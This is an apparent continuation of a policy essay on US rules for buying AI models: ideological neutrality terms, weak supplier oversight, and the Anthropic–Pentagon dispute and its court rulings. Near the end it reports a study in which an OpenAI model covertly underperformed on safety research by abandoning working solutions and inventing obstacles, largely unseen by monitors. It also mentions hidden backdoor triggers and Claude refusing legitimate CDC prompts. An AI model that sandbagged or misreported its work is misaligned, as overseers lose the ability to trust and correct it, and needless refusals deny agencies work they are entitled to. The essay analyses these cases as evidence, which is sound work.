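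To apply the swap test, suppose a later president kept the rest of the order word for word but replaced DEI with "Christian nationalism", defined to include the incorporation of concepts such as traditional marriage. Most supporters of the present order would regard the new one as a political instruction to suppliers, even though its ban would still formally cover every dogma.

Officials seem to have noticed the problem. Vought's memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". GSA's first draft restored the example, and its revised draft of June 2026 removed it, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The revision lists ways a contractor might introduce a partisan judgment, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. This is a better rule because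 an auditor can look for such conduct whichever side benefits. However, the order itself still names DEI, as does the Pentagon's strategy.

### Who checks the supplier

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of nonpartisan AI but argues that M-26-04 won't achieve it. Suppliers run the bias tests, choose how much detail to give and can tune their models to do well on familiar benchmarks. M-26-04 doesn't provide for independent evaluation, although an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI does. A model card can satisfy the minimum list and contain nothing on politics. Hickok notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

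Hickok also objects that complaints about a model's outputs go to the supplier, which has an interest in ignoring them. This is only partly right. Vought requires each agency to set up its own process for staff to report violations, although the public has no such channel.

Grok is the hardest test of the rule so far. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying or using Grok violates the order. It cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and outputs casting doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. These are factual errors, so they fall under the order's truth-seeking requirement, and xAI couldn't excuse them by publishing the instructions it gives Grok. The coalition's evidence came from the public chatbot. The version that agencies use may behave differently, but an agency could test it to find out.

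Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". Hickok found that, as of March 2026, the administration had not imposed any and Grok remained in wide use. No refusal or termination under the neutrality rule has become public since. The government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes it, arose from a separate dispute over limits on lawful use. Since no supplier appears to have lost a contract for bias, the inaction on Grok doesn't by itself show that the administration favours xAI.

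Some of the penalties would hardly deter suppliers. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI charged $1, so withholding payment would cost either company very little. The cost of removing a model from an agency's systems could be substantial, as could the loss of later contracts at full price. But suppliers will fear these only if they expect an agency to act, and the order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. An administration can therefore decide for itself whether to act against a political lean that it likes.

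GSA's first draft was tougher and let the government test any model with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose. This answers the objection about self-assessment but gives officials great power over suppliers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil society organisations warned that tests based on undefined terms such as "objectivity" would let officials decide almost at will which models comply. They asked GSA to remove the neutrality provision. The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, but it should disclose its standards so that suppliers and the public can tell whether a finding of bias is politically motivated.

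Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that also objected to parts of the revised draft, including the neutrality principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA issued the clause on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October and included changes that some industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

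### Free speech and the government as customer

EPIC and its partners also fear that the rule could push developers to change their models to suit an administration's political goals. A developer usually sells much the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract could alter the answers millions of private users receive. The government could not order that change directly, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government control.

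Defenders reply that the government is only choosing what to buy. A department that commissions a pamphlet can reject a draft opposing its policy, and nobody has a right to sell the department a chatbot. Under the order, the government should be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work.

This reply is sound as long as the condition applies only to what the government buys. American law limits conditions on public funding in a similar way. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that American groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded work. A neutrality term for the version of a model that an agency uses is probably acceptable by that standard, and a supplier can often meet it with a separate system prompt. A threat to cancel contracts because of what a company's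 public chatbot tells private users would be much harder to defend. NSPM-11 comes closer to allowing such a threat than the order does, because it permits termination for a company's "pattern of conduct" and does not limit this to conduct under the contract.

M-26-04 is also mild, which supports the defenders' case. It mostly requires documents, lets suppliers choose their methods and does not make them reveal sensitive technical data. A company that publishes its guidelines and answers an agency's questions has little reason to change its public product. These limits make the memorandum a small threat to free speech, but they also make it weak protection against a slanted model. Hickok wants stricter scrutiny, whereas EPIC and its partners want the provision removed. Independent tests of the version an agency uses, against a published standard that names no party's ideas, would meet most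 of Hickok's objections without giving officials the discretion that EPIC fears.

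## Whether a supplier's values may limit military use

No supplier is publicly known to have lost a contract under the US neutrality rule, but Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts in a dispute over limits on military use. Officials called the limits ideological, while Anthropic defended them on grounds of safety and its own values. Whether a supplier may impose such limits depends partly on whether it writes them into a contract or trains the model to refuse. The supplier's values may also influence the answers the model does give.

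### Contract terms, refusals and coloured answers

Suppose an officer asks a model for a plan to monitor the phone records of ten million Americans. If only the contract forbids this, the model writes the plan and the department breaks its contract. If the supplier has trained the model to refuse, the officer gets no plan, even if the contract allows the work. A model trained to value privacy might also write the plan but exaggerate the legal obstacles. The officer might never notice the exaggeration, though a refusal would be obvious.

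In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how these layers worked at the Pentagon. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions. Its commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy was purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

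The appeals court in Washington paid more attention to the training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), which describes Claude's constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that its principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has described the training as giving Claude an identity, character and values. A model that values privacy may well judge a surveillance plan more harshly than one that doesn't, so it is reasonable to worry that a model's values will slant its answers. But the constitution doesn't show that any military briefing was slanted.

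### The demand for any lawful use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of Claude's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks targets and attacks them without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked for an "all lawful uses" term, under which the supplier could set no limits beyond those in law. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the term, in the same strategy that bars ideological "tuning".

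Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a claim that tests could confirm or refute. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. That is mainly a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and a critic could reply that Congress should make it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and did not second-guess its expertise. But the company also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so the dispute was about values as well as reliability.

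Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

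Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and wrote of the "ideological whims of Big Tech". In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

People dispute how far a state should go in using force and watching its citizens, and the two limits reflect one side of that dispute. They are not partisan in the ordinary sense, though, since they would bind a Democratic administration as tightly as a Republican one.

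Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that a "policy preference" was "baked into the model". He was objecting to how the model was trained, but the contract term he was negotiating covered how it could be used. Accepting that term would have removed Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance without changing the constitution or any effect it has on Claude's answers. The government later told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company.

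### The Pentagon's argument

1. A developer's values shape what its model writes and what it refuses to write.
2. The developer can reshape those values in every new version.
3. The buyer can't inspect a model well enough to find out what has changed.
4. Military decisions belong to commanders who answer to elected leaders, not to a company.
5. Therefore the armed forces should not depend on a supplier that insists on its own limits.

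Anthropic answered premise 1 by pointing to its record. It said that, apart from the talks about restrictions, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The Pentagon's security agency had also granted the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two limits in force. This is good evidence that the limits had not interfered with much work, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's values had not influenced Claude's answers, because satisfied users may not notice such influence and a security clearance does not test for it.

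The dispute over premise 2 changed as the case went on. In the four-page memo supporting the designations, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and can only train a replacement, which the department tests before approving. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

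That argument is harder to answer, because the Pentagon can't keep one tested version for ever without falling behind. The 30-day deadline in its own strategy makes the problem worse.

On premise 3, Anthropic pointed to the Pentagon's testing. The department and outside cloud companies give each new model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why such tests would miss a hidden bias. They might miss one that appears only with a hidden trigger, like the marker in Betley and colleagues' experiments. But any supplier could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that signs an any-lawful-use contract can hide a preference as easily as one that refuses. If a supplier has published a constitution,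 testers can at least use it to decide which biases to look for.

Amodei accepted premise 4. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A commander can also plan around a ban that both sides know about in advance. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, a company employee could have decided whether an urgent operation went ahead as planned. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

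The two sides also disagree about a real operation. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company did not object to that use.

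Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, arguing that a vendor's power to withhold or alter an important technology, or to attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This seems right, since a planner who doesn't know whether a contract covers tomorrow's mission has a problem whatever the supplier's motives. But a clearer contract or a second supplier could solve much of that problem.

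### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement provision that Congress enacted after concerns in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
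| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Why officials acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come first | Could follow the exclusion, because the matter was urgent |
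| Result | Strikes down the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Leaves the exclusion in place |

Lin based the finding of retaliation on what officials wrote and did. Michael wrote in the memo that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

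The judge also ruled that the measures went far beyond any such fear, because they covered agencies with no role in national security and private business unrelated to the military. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit's majority started from the wording of the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the court found that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The majority held that this could count as manipulating a product to deny its function, even if the company's intentions were good. Because Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour in each new version, the majority did not need to find a hidden switch. It also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely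 without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

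Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not an honest and open restriction on use. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

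The two courts can both be right about the laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, which requires an adversary. The courts disagree more directly about why the Pentagon acted. The majority has good reason to say that the refusal of the contract term mattered, because Hegseth made his threat conditional on it. But the refusal explains the exclusion from military systems better than it explains a ban at every civilian agency, which was at issue in Lin's case but not in the appeals court's.

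Henderson's warning about the definition is persuasive. Every developer shapes what its model will do, and the majority's examples of Anthropic's restrictions include one against making biological and nuclear weapons. If good motives don't matter, almost any trained refusal could qualify as manipulation, and the main protection left is the Secretary's duty to find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

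On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

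### Whether values make the work worse

Neither ruling settles whether a model's trained values harm its work. The best-documented refusals in the case occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The order does not specify the prompts, but a disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, even though developers have good reasons to block such questions from the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

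The episode shows that a refusal suited to the public can obstruct legitimate government work. Defence organisations therefore have a reason to test the exact version their officers will use, with requests from those officers' jobs. The episode provides little evidence about Claude Gov, which has different safeguards, and no evidence about politically slanted answers.

A model's refusals also don't reliably predict how it will advise on war. It might refuse to describe a nerve agent and still recommend a nuclear strike in a wargame. In Payne's simulated crises, Claude used tactical nuclear strikes more often than rival models did, so the Pentagon can't assume that a model trained to avoid harm will be too dovish.

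A finding about another company's model further supports the Pentagon's argument. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

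The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

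This is good evidence for premises 1 and 3, since a model did worse work when it appeared to have doubts, and its own developer had trouble detecting this. A static model could have the same fault, so Anthropic's assurance that it can't alter Claude after delivery doesn't answer this concern. But the experiment did not involve military work, and a model might have no such doubts about planning a lawful strike. The experiment also doesn't support excluding one company, because the model came from OpenAI, which had already agreed to supply the Pentagon for lawful operational use, and nobody appears to have designed the behaviour. A contract term about permitted uses would not have prevented the behaviour.

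A defence ministry could test for the same fault with paired tasks. It could ask for a flight schedule to deliver bombs and an otherwise identical one to deliver food, then have planners grade both without knowing which was which. If the true success rates were 10% and 16%, the ministry would need about 490 independently graded items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A handful of demonstrations before a purchase would almost certainly be too few to detect it.

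### Which limits a supplier can defend

A limit on military use is easiest to justify when the supplier writes it into the contract, because the customer can read it, bargain over it and buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal deprived it of one good model but left it able to do anything the law allows. If only one company had a sufficiently capable model, or if every supplier imposed the same ban, private firms would in effect be setting military policy, and voters could not remove them. The Pentagon's point about accountability would then be much stronger, and the legislature should decide which uses to permit.

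The swap test also applies here. Someone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse surveillance work should also accept a supplier that refuses to let the government use its model to enforce gun laws. Supporters of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic should ask whether a later president could use the same power against the supplier that refused the gun-law work. Most people could accept a company's right to turn down work and the government's right to choose another vendor. A government power to punish a company's unrelated business is harder to accept, whichever party holds it.

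Trained refusals need stricter conditions, because they can stop work that the contract allows. A supplier should list the kinds of request its model will decline, and the model should decline openly so that an officer can turn to another tool or to a person. A supplier can't justify values that slant an intelligence estimate or quietly make a plan worse, because the customer never agreed to them and can't see them.

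The armed forces can also reduce their exposure to changes in a supplier's next version without excluding the supplier. A contract could require the company to disclose changes to its model's constitution and other guidelines, and to keep the old version running until the new one passes the department's tests. The department would still receive improvements, and it would have a chance to catch an unwelcome change in the model's values before it affected an operation.
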